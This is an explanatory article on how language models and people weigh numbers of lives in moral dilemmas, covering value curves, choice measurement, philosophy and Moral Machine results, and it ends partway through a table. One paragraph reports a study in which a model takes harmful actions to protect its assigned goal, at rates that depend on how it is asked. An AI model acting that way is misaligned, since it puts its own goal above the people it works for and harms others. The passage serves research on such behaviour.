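# How language models weigh numbers of lives and risk in moral choices

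## What it means for a choice to depend on the number of lives

Language models are programs that generate text. People now ask them questions about medicine, charity and public policy where the number of people helped or harmed matters. Researchers have given these models moral dilemmas and varied the numbers, using methods that psychologists and economists developed for human subjects. They measure *scope sensitivity*, which is how much a judgment changes when the number of people affected changes. A judgment shows *scope insensitivity* when it changes far less than that number does, or not at all.

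Suppose a flood has stranded one person on an island to the north and one or more people on an island to the south. The only rescue ship can reach just one island before the water covers both. A researcher asks a model where to send the ship, and repeats the question with 1, 10 and 1,000 people on the southern island.

With one person on each island, the model has no reason to prefer either, so if it still favours one, it does so out of some habit unrelated to lives, such as choosing whichever option comes first. The larger numbers raise four separate questions. The first is whether the model sends the ship to the bigger group at all. The second is how strong that tendency is, including whether it holds 99 times in 100 or only 60, and whether it still holds if the southern trip might fail. The third is whether the value the model places on a group grows in proportion to the group's size,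 so that 1,000 people count for a hundred times as much as 10. The fourth is whether the model would still go south if the only channel ran over a swimmer, so that saving the group meant killing someone.

The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others. A model might always pick the bigger group, yet value 1,000 lives barely more than 10 and refuse to kill the swimmer to save either number. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports a similar case, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged it impermissible to push a stranger off a footbridge to save five workers from a runaway trolley, because pushing uses the stranger as a mere means. That judgment doesn't show how much weight the model gave to the five lives.

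Proportion is the hardest of the four to measure. If a model always prefers saving 10 people to saving 1, and saving 1,000 to saving 1, its choices are consistent with any value that rises with the number of people, however slowly. To measure proportion, researchers need to compare lives with a different good, add a chance of failure, or use the randomness in the model's answers.

### Curves for the value of lives

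Researchers usually describe this dependence with a *value function* v(n), the value that a chooser's decisions imply for saving or losing n lives. The function summarises choices, and it can fit a model's choices even if the model contains no such number. Most of the literature uses one of three forms. The linear form makes v(n) proportional to n. The power form is n^α, where an exponent α below 1 bends the curve downward and α = 1 gives the linear form. The logarithmic form is a·ln(n) + b, with a and b estimated from the choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic form for quantities of many goods, including human lives, and reported that it often fitted very well.

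In the table, one life has a value of 1 under every form. The exponent 0.88 is the standard estimate from people's choices, and 0.5 gives a stronger curve for comparison.

| Lives saved | Linear: n | Power: n^0.88 | Power: n^0.5 | Logarithmic: 1 + ln(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 58 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 437 | 32 | 7.9 |

Every column except the linear one shows *diminishing sensitivity*, meaning each additional life adds less to the value function than the one before. The square-root curve (exponent 0.5) and the logarithmic curve are almost equal at 10 lives but differ by a factor of four at 1,000, so researchers cannot distinguish them using only small numbers of lives.

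In the logarithmic column, the constant b is partly a convention, because choices between options reveal differences in value but not where zero lies. The claim that "1,000 lives are worth 7.9 times one life" therefore holds only because the table sets b to 1. Whatever the value of b, each tenfold increase in lives adds the same amount, here 2.3. The curve also falls to minus infinity as n approaches zero, so it gives no sensible value for saving nobody.

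*Elasticity* measures a curve's steepness as the percentage change in value per percentage change in the number of lives, or (dv/dn)·(n/v). A linear curve has an elasticity of 1 everywhere, and a completely scope-insensitive curve has an elasticity of 0. A power curve has elasticity α at every n, which is why researchers like to report the exponent. If α = 0.5, for example, one per cent more lives adds about half a per cent more value. The elasticity of the logarithmic curve in the table falls as the number of lives grows, from 1 at one life to 0.30 at ten and 0.13 at a thousand.

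Exponents for models can be very small. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models rated how good or bad various sums of money would feel. Power curves fitted to the ratings of nine post-trained models had exponents from 0.01 to 0.37. With an exponent of 0.37, a sum a thousand times larger gets a rating about 13 times stronger, and with an exponent of 0.01, the rating is only 7 per cent stronger. The human figure of 0.88 comes from choices rather than ratings, so the difference in task may explain some of the gap.

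### From value to choice

Neither people nor models choose the same way every time, so a value function needs a companion that turns differences in value into probabilities. The *logistic choice rule* is the common one:

P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v(A) − v(B))/s))

The probability of choosing A is one half when the two options have equal value, and it rises along an S-shaped curve towards 1 as A's advantage grows. The number s sets the amount of noise in the choice, and a smaller s makes the rise steeper.

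This rule rests on an assumption about unseen mental noise when applied to human subjects, but it is closer to a description of how language models produce answers, as Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. A model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, then draws one token at random with probability proportional to e^(logit/temperature), where temperature is a setting that controls how random the draw is. If the possible answers are "A" and "B", the odds between them depend on the gap between their logits exactly as the logistic rule requires, with temperature in the place of s. The proof does not guarantee that this gap depends on the number of lives in any orderly way, so that has to be tested by experiment.

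When choices are noisy, how often a chooser picks the larger group reveals the shape of its curve. If s = 3 and the choice is between 10 people and 1, a linear chooser picks the larger group 95 per cent of the time and a logarithmic chooser 68 per cent. If the choice is between 1,000 people and 991, the linear chooser still picks the larger group 95 per cent of the time, because the difference is still nine lives. The logarithmic chooser picks it only about 50 per cent of the time, because only the ratio between the groups matters on its curve, and that ratio is almost 1.

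The rule also limits what choice probabilities can show about the strength of a preference, because doubling both s and every value leaves the probabilities unchanged. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, which used investment portfolios, the parameter that converts value into logits was nearly forty times as large for Google's Gemma 4 (31B) as for Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B), at 1.482 and 0.039. So a model that picks the larger group 99 times in 100 may place no more value on lives than one that picks it 70 times in 100; its choices may just be less noisy. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the option with the higher logit, so its sampled answers give no information about the strength of the preference.

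Mazeika and colleagues use a similar rule instead of the logistic one. They assume that the value of each outcome varies from one question to the next along a bell curve with its own mean and spread. This also gives an S-shaped curve, and in practice the choice between the two rules matters much less than the choice of v.

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured such a curve for numbers of lives. The dilemmas offered an action that would save some people and sacrifice others, at ratios from one saved per ten sacrificed to ten saved per one. Most models produced the S shape when the dilemmas were presented as text. Llama-3.2-90B took the action with a probability of about 0.1 at the worst ratio and 0.6 at the best. If its curve is logistic in the logarithm of the ratio, those two points imply that the probability is about 0.29 when the numbers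 are equal and reaches 0.5 only when about five people are saved for each one sacrificed. The model therefore responds to the numbers but is also biased against acting. An analyst who fits the curve without a constant term for this bias will mistake it for insensitivity to the number of lives.

### Reading a model's choice

The discussion so far assumes that the researcher knows what the model chose. Researchers can determine this in several ways, which sometimes give different results.

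The simplest way to measure how often a model chooses each option is to ask it the same question many times and count the answers. This works with any model, but a hundred answers give a percentage that is accurate only to within about ten points either way. If the developer has released the model's weights, a researcher can read the probabilities of the first answer token directly, which gives the exact odds of "A" against "B" in one pass through the model. Buchanan and Foster read the logits of seven such models and relied mainly on repeated sampling for five commercial ones.

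Both methods usually rest on a *forced choice*, a question that makes the model pick one of two options. The model's answer can depend on the order of the options as well as their content. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical portfolios, Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 put practically all their probability on one label. Asking twice, with the options swapped the second time, can correct for this. If the logit gap between "A" and "B" is a bias plus the true difference in the first order, it is the bias minus the true difference in the second. Subtracting the second gap from the first and halving the result gives the true difference.

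Another weakness of token probabilities is that some of the probability may fall outside the offered answers. Llama 3.1 (70B) put about a quarter of it on tokens other than the two labels. Researchers commonly rescale the probabilities of "A" and "B" to add up to 1, which hides any refusal that would have begun with "I'm sorry". *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the answers that models went on to write. It found that the probabilities badly misrepresented those answers and were particularly doubtful where a sensitive topic made refusal likely. The models it tested are now old. Newer *reasoning models* add a complication because they write out intermediate steps before answering, so their first token begins those steps instead of stating a choice.

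Ratings avoid the forced choice by having the model score one outcome on its own, perhaps from 0 to 10. But because the scale has a maximum, a model that rates one death at 9 can rate a thousand deaths only one point higher. Its ratings will look scope-insensitive regardless of what it would have chosen. The money ratings in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* had this problem, as even small amounts were often rated near the maximum.

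Refusals can distort results more than any of these. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o whether "I" should pull the lever in the trolley problem, where pulling it diverts a trolley from five people towards one. The model answered yes 14 per cent of the time, and 69 per cent of its responses were refusals or gave no clear answer. Support for pulling the lever is therefore 14 per cent if those responses count as opposition, but about 45 per cent if they are excluded. Support rises to 99 or 100 per cent when the prompt asks whether pulling the lever is morally permissible or describes the scene in full. Nine days earlier, the same prompt to the same version of the model had produced 30 per cent support. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters. Whatever the cause, differences of ten or fifteen points between studies of commercial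 models deserve little weight unless someone has replicated them.

The forced choice also hides indifference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy. The models gave one of those answers in 48 to 100 per cent of comparisons. The rate may well be lower for rescue dilemmas, because lives are easier to count than values. Even so, a 55–45 split in a forced choice could reflect a faint preference or none.

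*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) is the clearest example of how much a result can change with the way a model is asked. They gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 94 scenarios in which it could keep a goal only by doing harm. Its rate of choosing harm was 0.375 when they read the answer token, 0.478 when the model described its next step in a sentence, and 0.738 when it had to issue a command to a software tool. In a simulated mailbox, where the model had to find the facts for itself, the rate fell to 0.028, but this is weak evidence of restraint because 84 per cent of those runs never reached a decision. Among the runs that did, roughly one in six ended in harm.

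In the same experiments, the model's action closely matched the answer token when one directly followed the other. When the researchers inserted the harmful answer token and then asked the model to act on it, the model took the harmful action about 98 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent after the refusing token. The match is weaker when the scenario or the form of the answer changes, so a value curve fitted to one-letter answers is best read as describing only those answers until someone tests it elsewhere.

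### Whether every life should count the same

Researchers usually compare these curves with the *linear benchmark*, which counts every life the same, so that v(n) is proportional to n. Under uncertainty, it favours the option with the most *expected lives*, the number at stake multiplied by the probability of saving or losing them. This assumes that the chooser takes stated probabilities at face value; a separate curve, the probability-weighting function, describes choosers who do not. The benchmark is appealing because it avoids results like that of the square-root curve, on which the thousandth person rescued adds about one sixty-third as much value as the first, despite having just as much to lose.

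Taurek (1977) argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* that when a rescuer can save either one stranger or five others, the numbers by themselves give no reason to save the five. Parfit (1978) gave the best-known reply in *Innumerate Ethics*.

In one argument, Taurek claims that if David owned the means of rescue, he could permissibly save himself instead of the five. Taurek then reasons that whatever is permissible for David is permissible for a bystander, so the bystander has no duty to save the five. Parfit rejects the step from David to the bystander because David's permission is to save himself, and a bystander who picks David is not saving his own life. Parfit points out that without this distinction, the argument would have unacceptable implications. Since I may save my own arm at the cost of a stranger's life, it would follow that I may also save one stranger's arm and let another stranger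 die.

Taurek also doubted that losses to different people add up. Fifty people's mild headaches, he argued, do not amount to anyone having a migraine. Parfit agrees that nobody feels the total but thinks this is irrelevant. He argues that a person can sensibly judge fifty of their own headaches to be worse than one migraine, and that the same comparison makes sense when fifty people have one headache each. He allows that one very great harm might take priority over any number of much smaller ones, but this doesn't support Taurek's view of the flood case, where everyone stands to lose the same thing.

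The third strand is equality. Taurek would flip a coin to decide between saving David and saving five others, which gives all six people an even chance. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* notes how hard this is to accept when the choice is between David and five million. Parfit argued that equality supports saving the larger number: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, argues that equality supports neither Parfit nor Taurek. The argument borrows from voting theory and seems right. Parfit's principle resembles majority rule, and Taurek's resembles unanimity, under which any single voter can block a decision. Both rules treat voters as equals, because swapping two voters' names never changes the result. The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon had tried to settle the dispute by adding that each person's presence must make a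 difference: if one against one is a tie, a second person on one side should break the tie. Muñoz answers that equality does not require this, since a two-thirds rule also treats voters equally, though many single votes make no difference under it.

*Don't Count on Taurek* raises a different objection, that Taurek's view leads to inconsistent choices. On Muñoz's account, Taurek lets a rescuer choose freely between saving Al and saving Bob, and between saving Al and saving both Bob and Cait. But he does not let the rescuer save Bob alone when Cait could also be saved without further sacrifice. If freedom to choose means equal value, then Al equals Bob, Al equals the pair, and the pair beats Bob, which no value function can satisfy. A defender can reply that being free to choose either option does not make them equal in value. This reply saves the view, but a curve v(n) can then no longer describe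 it.

Parfit's argument, even if it succeeds completely, does not establish the linear benchmark. "More count for more" requires only that v(n) rise with n, and a logarithmic curve also rises. It is an ordinary position to think that the rescuer must save the larger group but have no opinion on whether 1,000 lives matter a hundred times as much as 10. Proportionality also requires each life to add the same amount, however many others are at stake.

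Taurek's position would also be easy to misread in a model's answers. A model that followed it would split evenly between the islands at 10 people and at 1,000, and so would a model that ignored the numbers. To tell the two apart, a further question could ask whether a ship going to the southern island should bring back one of the people there or all ten, when bringing all ten is just as easy. Taurek's view requires bringing all ten.

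## How people value lives as the number grows

When researchers ask people to put a monetary value on saving lives, the amounts rise far more slowly than in proportion to the number of lives, and in some experiments they fall. Studies of language models often compare their results with this human pattern. The comparison depends on how quickly people's valuations rise with the number of lives, and on whether money, the usual measure, reflects how much people value those lives.

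### Surveys about birds and lakes

The best-known result comes from a survey about saving birds. After its tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected claims for harm to wildlife that most people would never see. Economists price such losses with *contingent valuation*, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something that isn't sold in any market. Exxon funded experiments on whether the method works. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) surveyed people at two shopping malls near Atlanta about waste-oil ponds where migrating waterfowl died. Each person read that covering the ponds would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The three groups offered to pay an average of $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 in each group.

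A hundredfold increase in birds therefore raised the average offer by a tenth, an elasticity of 0.02. The averages are imprecise, because each rests on fewer than 300 answers and a few people offered $1,000 or more, but even with a 95 per cent margin of error the elasticity is below about 0.1. The statistical model most favourable to scope sensitivity put the averages at $81, $80 and $123, which gives an elasticity of 0.09. The study therefore rules out anything close to a proportional increase in this survey, but it doesn't show that people ignored the number of birds altogether. Its researchers calculated that samples at least twice as large could have made some of the differences significant. In a companion experiment, people offered an average of $144 to limit the damage from small oil spills, but only $95 to limit the damage from small and large spills together.

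Economists who relied on contingent valuation blamed the surveys for this insensitivity. Carson (1997) conceded in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* that surveys can produce it, but argued that careful design, pretesting and administration generally avoid it. Respondents may treat a vaguely described good as a symbol of a larger one, or doubt that anyone will deliver it. They may also infer benefits that the question doesn't mention. Suppose one group is told that buying a habitat will protect five endangered species, and another is told that buying it will protect two of them. People in the second group may conclude that all five will benefit anyway, in which case both groups are paying for the same thing.

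Carson also rechecked an often repeated claim by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to preserve fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area. Kahneman had published a graph but no statistical test. Carson read the amounts off the graph and found that residents would pay 50 per cent more for the larger programme. He also counted more than thirty tests with independent samples, though critics had said that few existed outside the work of Exxon and Kahneman.

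The defence is persuasive against the claim that surveys can never detect scope, but it shows much less about how steeply values rise with quantity. A survey passes the usual test if people offer more money for a larger quantity, so even an elasticity of 0.1 would pass in a large enough sample. Carson stresses that economic theory alone predicts only the direction of the difference. In 2010 Boyle, one of the researchers on the bird study, wrote in a foreword to the reissue of Desvousges and colleagues that detecting a response to scope was still difficult.

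### Gifts to one child, two or eight

People may value birds differently from human beings, so the flat response might not apply to human lives. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) asked students at a Swedish university to give money to children in need, showing each child's name and photograph. In one experiment, 168 students earned 70 kronor for completing a survey and could donate any of it to Save the Children. Students gave an average of 24.5 kronor after reading about one child and 21.5 after reading about two.

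In another experiment, 107 students decided how much to give to one, two and eight children, knowing that the researchers would pick one decision at random and carry it out. The average gift fell slightly as the number of children grew, from 24.9 kronor for one child to 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. The elasticity from one child to eight is about −0.08. Hypothetical gifts fell further, from 37.7 kronor for one child to 26.3 for two in a sample of 208, and from 31.8 for one child to 20.0 for eight in a sample of 131.

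The researchers call this decline *compassion fade*. With real money it is small, and the drop from 24.5 to 21.5 kronor is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. These gifts are also hard to read as a value function, because twenty kronor buys the same amount of food whether one child eats it or two share it. A donor who cared only about the total good done would therefore have no reason to give more for two children. The linear benchmark predicts neither a doubled gift nor a smaller one here, so the decline still needs an explanation.

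### Spending a flood budget

A better test fixes the number of people the money will save. *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler, 2026) reports such a test on 25 UK residents, with data from 2019. Participants imagined that they were government ministers deciding how much to spend on twelve projects to prevent flood deaths, six in the UK and six abroad. The researchers told them how many people each project would save and let them give it anything from nothing to £100,000. The instructions warned against unnecessary spending, since the money could go to other worthy causes.

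Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler give average spending per life. Multiplying by the number of lives gives the total for each project:

| Lives saved in the UK | Given per life | Implied total | Elasticity from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £13,175 | £13,175 | – |
| 5 | £2,972 | £14,860 | 0.07 |
| 32 | £721 | £23,072 | 0.24 |
| 10,812 | £7.04 | about £76,100 | 0.21 |

From 1 life to 32, the total rises by a factor of 1.75, an elasticity of ln(1.75)/ln(32), or about 0.16. Participants spent a little less on projects abroad, but the researchers found no clear difference in how steeply spending rose. A logarithmic curve fitted to all twelve projects climbed by about £13,800 for each tenfold increase in lives.

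The £100,000 cap lowers these estimates. At £13,175 a life, proportional spending on 32 people would come to £421,600, more than four times the cap. Even if every participant had given the full £100,000 to save 32 people, the elasticity between 1 and 32 lives would have been only 0.58. At 10,812 lives the average is three-quarters of the maximum, so many participants must have been at or near the cap, and the top of the curve is weak evidence of what they would have spent without it.

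Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler reply that the cap hardly mattered at small numbers, because only two or three of the 25 participants chose the £100,000 maximum for 1, 5 or 32 lives at home. But two participants giving that much add £8,000 to the average, and three add £12,000, so they account for most of the average of £13,175 spent on one life. They also could not give more as the number of lives rose.

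If the same two people chose the maximum each time, the other 23 raised their average spending from about £5,600 for one life to £16,400 for thirty-two, an elasticity of 0.31. If the same three did, the other 22 went from about £1,300 to £12,600, an elasticity of 0.65. The averages can't show which is closer to the truth, so 0.16 is better treated as a low estimate. The typical participant may have been much more sensitive to the number of lives, though their spending still rose less than proportionally. The researchers advise caution about the spending results until someone repeats them with a larger sample, and they suggest removing the cap.

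The same participants also read 200 headlines in a brain scanner. Each headline gave the number of real people at risk, the country and the danger, and two seconds later the word "ALIVE" or "DEAD" appeared. In another 100 trials, the participants' own lottery credits were at risk. Responses in several brain areas grew with the number of credits at stake. No area responded more strongly to larger numbers of British lives, and many responded more weakly, including a region behind the right temple that researchers link to imagining other people's perspectives. For lives abroad, responses in several areas were low for a single person, higher for groups of 2 to 500, and low again above 500. The researchers tested for this pattern only after seeing it in their plots, although earlier work had suggested it.

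The falling responses do not indicate falling concern. In three regions the researchers chose in advance, the gap between the response to deaths and the response to survival widened as the number of victims grew. After the scan, participants rated headlines with more victims as more negative, and the same participants' spending had increased with the number of lives.

### Feelings that do not add up

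One explanation of the curve is that giving depends on feeling, which doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people in need. Västfjäll and colleagues argue that attention and mental images produce a quick sense that something is good or bad, and that this sense moves people to act. One child is easy to picture. A second child divides the viewer's attention, and a crowd offers no one in particular to picture. This account also fits the identifiable victim effect, people's tendency to give more to one named person than to people described only by a statistic.

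In the experiment with one, two and eight children, the researchers recorded electrical activity in the cheek muscle used in smiling. This activity was highest for one child and much lower for two or eight. It statistically accounted for the differences in gifts, while activity in the frowning muscle did not. In the study with hypothetical gifts to one or two children, the donors' good feeling about giving also accounted for the difference in gifts, but their belief that the gift would help did not.

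Presentation also mattered. The average hypothetical gift was 32.1 kronor for eight children shown together in one photograph as a family, 20.0 for eight unrelated children, and 31.8 for a single child. This is consistent with people responding to a family as a single unit, but each group had only about 26 people. Measuring people's feelings alongside their gifts also can't establish that the feelings caused the gifts.

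The account explains the shape of the curve less well. It implies that feeling should fade, but total value could then level off, fall or keep rising slowly. Västfjäll and colleagues suggest that total value may rise at first and later decline. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues had earlier named diminishing sensitivity to lives *psychophysical numbing* in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996). They compared it to the way people notice changes in a physical stimulus less as it gets stronger. This comparison gives the curve a shape, but doesn't explain why people should respond to lives as they do to a physical stimulus.

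### Comparison with remembered death tolls

In 2009, Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara proposed a different explanation for the curve, which Olivola summarised in the British Academy Review (2010). On their account, people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they remember, not by using a fixed scale. Its shock value is the fraction of those remembered tolls that it equals or exceeds. Because most deadly events kill few people, an increase from 10 deaths to 20 exceeds many more remembered tolls, while an increase from 1,000 to 1,010 exceeds almost no more.

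On this account, people use the same rule of judgment, but the shape of the curve depends on the mix of events each person remembers. Suppose the frequency of events with n deaths is proportional to n^(−b). If b equals 1, the fraction overtaken grows with ln(n), which gives the logarithmic curve. If b is below 1, the fraction grows roughly as a power of n with exponent 1 − b. If b is above 1, it levels off, because events above a certain size are too rare to matter.

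*Searching Choices* (Moat, Olivola and colleagues, 2016) describes how Olivola and Sagara tested the idea. They collected death tolls from real disasters, from headlines in Google's news archive and from events that participants recalled unprompted. All three sets roughly followed a power law, with large tolls more common in the news than in reality. In an experiment, changing the tolls that participants had in mind changed how they judged new ones. Sensitivity to fatalities also diminished more sharply as tolls rose in Japan and the United States than in India and Indonesia, where large disasters are more common. Countries differ in many other ways, so the experiment is better evidence than this comparison. The feelings account doesn't obviously predict the experiment's result.

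### What text would teach a model

If the ranking account is right about people, it suggests a prediction for language models, which learn from text full of death tolls. A model that judged a toll by its rank among the tolls in its training text would have a value curve that depended on that text. Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues, in *The More Who Die, the Less We Care* (2020), supply the counts needed to work this out. They searched New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007, online news from 2010 to 2016 and comments on the discussion site Reddit from 2007 to 2016 for phrases such as "fifteen people died". They found 118,278 texts that gave a number of deaths. Adding up their counts gives the share of mentions that a toll would exceed:

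| Death toll | New York Times | Online news | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 44% | 56% |
| 100 | 80% | 81% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 97% | 61% |

A model trained only on news should give the step from 10 deaths to 100 about twice as much weight as the step from 100 to 1,000, with only the last 3 or 4 per cent of the scale covering everything above 1,000. This curve bends more than a logarithmic one, on which every tenfold step counts equally. A model trained only on Reddit comments should barely distinguish 10 deaths from 1,000 but sharply distinguish 1,000 from several million, because 39 per cent of the Reddit mentions involve at least 1,000 deaths, many of them loose talk of millions dying.

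Actual models train on both kinds of text and much else, and developers then train them further on how to answer, so a model probably won't match either curve exactly. The tolls in text are also a skewed sample of real deaths. Our World in Data's *How many deaths make a natural disaster newsworthy* reports an estimate that nearly 40,000 people must die in a food shortage to get the same chance of US television coverage as one person killed by a volcano. A more direct test would be to change the tolls a model sees just before the question. If the model ranks a toll against others in the prompt, a prompt full of large disasters should make it more sensitive to differences between large numbers, whereas a model with a fixed value function would be no more sensitive than before.

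A model might also learn from the tone of text. Bhatia and colleagues averaged ratings of how pleasant each text's words are. In both news collections, the most negative language accompanied death tolls of 10 to 99, and articles mentioning 1,000 or more deaths were more positive than those mentioning one to nine. Reddit comments showed no such trend in pleasantness, although words of fear and anger became rarer at the highest tolls in all three collections. This is weak evidence about what writers felt, since an article on a war or a famine may spend most of its length on history, politics or aid. A model could still learn the association between tolls and tone. Because a toll's rank never falls as the toll rises, a model that rated 5,000 deaths as less terrible than 50 would be showing the influence of tone rather than rank.

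### Whether the flat curve is a mistake

The simplest argument that people value lives irrationally is that their spending depends on how the lives are grouped. A minister who followed the average spending in the flood task would give £23,072 to one project that saved 32 people, but a total of £421,600, about eighteen times as much, to 32 projects that each saved one of those people. Each person's prospects are the same in both cases, so anyone who thinks each life counts equally seems bound to see this as an error.

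The first defence is that budgets are limited. A shopper who offers $80 for 2,000 birds can't be expected to offer $8,000 for 200,000, so it's unreasonable to demand that private spending rise in proportion to the number of birds. But limited budgets don't explain why the median stayed at $25, since most people who offered $25 could presumably have afforded $30. In the flood task, the money was imaginary and belonged to the government, so the constraint was the cap.

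Birds offer a further reason to doubt that value should be proportional to the number saved. A commenter on *Scope insensitivity*, a page on the forum LessWrong, points out that a small number of saved birds may soon breed until they fill their habitat, so the number alive later need not rise in proportion to the number saved. This argument supports someone who cares more about bird populations than about each bird's death, but it is hard to apply to strangers in a flood.

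Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch offered a less flattering explanation in 1992, that people asked to pay for a public good are buying moral satisfaction, and get roughly the same amount of it whatever their donation achieves. The smile-muscle results fit this, because the feeling that went with larger gifts was pleasant. On this reading a flat curve involves no contradiction, but it is also weak evidence of what donors think lives are worth. Carson objects that motives are irrelevant to economics so long as people would really pay, and that the theory behind this "warm glow" concerned voluntary gifts, while surveys usually propose taxes. This supports using the surveys to forecast what people would pay, but a payment made for satisfaction still doesn't measure the value of the lives saved.

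The spending amounts may also reflect guesses about cost rather than the value people place on lives. The flood task gave no price for any project, so participants might have tried to estimate one. A wall that protects one house can cost nearly as much as a wall that protects a street, so someone who valued every life equally but guessed sensibly at costs would still spend less per life as the number of lives grew. Guessing at costs would also answer the objection about grouping, since 32 separate walls do cost more than one. The published results don't show whether participants were estimating costs or judging value.

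Responses level off even on measures that don't involve money. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012), in *The Risks We Dread*, asked people how afraid they would be, from 0 to 10, of a disease expected to kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their own town. Among 83 Spanish students, fear rose by 1.4 points from 10 deaths to 100 but did not rise from 100 to 1,000. The pattern was similar for a factory accident and an earthquake. People's ratings of the bare numbers, and of losing that many euros, kept rising, so the leveling off wasn't simply a failure to tell large numbers apart.

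The researchers attribute the plateau to people's dread of losing their whole social circle, which had a median size of 77 in one of their samples. But the size of a person's circle correlated only weakly (0.11) with the number of deaths that frightened them most. Self-interest doesn't explain the plateau either, since a disease that kills 1,000 people in a town instead of 100 is ten times as likely to kill any given resident.

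Reactions to real deaths follow similar curves. *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic* compared language about death in tweets with each country's daily death count, and the fitted power curves had exponents between 0.085 and 0.36. In a 1999 laboratory study, Summers and colleagues had estimated an exponent of 0.32 for war deaths. Tweets also have a weakness as evidence, because people may have stopped posting about deaths as the pandemic became familiar.

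Donations after real disasters are more sensitive to scale than the experiments might suggest, but donors can still respond to the wrong number. *The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid* found that the amount given depends on how many people died and not on how many survivors were affected, even though only the survivors can benefit.

All these figures are well below the standard human exponent of 0.88, which comes from choices between gambles for money. None of them comes from choosing which of two groups to rescue. A model whose spending on lives had an elasticity of 0.2 would look much like the participants in the flood task, but very insensitive compared with the 0.88 exponent.

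## Preferring the larger group in Moral Machine dilemmas

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors which of two groups a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. Researchers have also given its dilemmas to dozens of language models, making this the broadest comparison of people and models on sparing a larger group. The dilemmas are much better for detecting a preference for the larger group than for measuring how the value of a group grows with its size.

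### The dilemmas and the effect measure

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million visitors between June 2016 and December 2017. In each dilemma, the car can stay on course or swerve, and either choice kills one group of one to five characters and spares the other. Visitors saw the two outcomes as drawings and clicked on the one they preferred.

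The dilemmas varied nine factors. Six describe the characters: species (humans or pets), number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three describe the situation: whether a group is inside the car or on the road, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car must swerve to spare them.

Two of the 13 dilemmas in each session were about number. According to the supplement by Awad and colleagues, a program put matching characters on both sides of these dilemmas, then added one to four extra characters to one side. The smaller group therefore had no advantage in age, status or any other trait. However, the extra characters could be dogs or cats, so the larger group did not always contain more people.

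The researchers summarise the choices with the *average marginal component effect*, which is the change in the probability of being spared when one factor changes, averaged over the settings of the other factors. An invented example for the number factor shows the calculation:

| Setting | Dilemmas | Larger group spared | Smaller group spared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crossing signal | 200 | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
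| Larger group crosses legally | 100 | 95% | 5% | 0.90 |
| Larger group crosses illegally | 100 | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |

The effect is the average of the three differences, (0.40 + 0.90 + 0.20)/3 = 0.50. Pooling all 400 dilemmas would give 0.475, because the first setting is twice as common as the others. The website also showed dilemmas without signals more often, and Awad and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this.

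For the number factor, the effect can be converted into a percentage. A chooser who spares the larger group with probability p spares the smaller one with probability 1 − p, so the effect, the difference between them, is 2p − 1. An effect of 0 means sparing each group half the time, 0.5 means sparing the larger group 75 per cent of the time, and 1 means always sparing it. A negative effect means sparing the smaller group more often.

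The effect of group size on human choices is about 0.5. Awad and colleagues plot it just above the 0.49 they report for sparing the young over the old, and only the preference for humans over pets is stronger. Most country averages are between about 0.4 and 0.6, and they tend to be higher in more individualistic countries. The participants were volunteers, mostly young men who had been to college, but reweighting the American answers to match the national population changed the estimate very little.

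### Early tests on models

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, turned the Moral Machine's drawings into text and asked four models which of two cases was "better for autonomous driving". The preference for the larger group was the strongest preference in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (7B), and the second strongest in GPT-4, after the preference for humans over pets. Google's PaLM 2 slightly preferred the smaller group.

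PaLM 2's explanations suggest that it sacrificed the larger group because it compared the groups' sizes incorrectly, not because it held an unusual moral view. When Takemoto asked why it had sacrificed the larger group, it often answered, "Because this will result in the death of fewer people." It gave the same reason in dilemmas about fitness, where the groups were equal in size. A negative effect can therefore come from miscounting, although an explanation written after a choice may not describe what produced the choice.

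*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the test to 52 models. The percentages in the table are derived from the 2p − 1 formula. All the models in the table are now old.

| Chooser | Effect for number | Larger group spared |
|---|---|---|
| People (Awad and colleagues) | about 0.5 | about 75% |
| GPT-4 | above 0.9 | above 95% |
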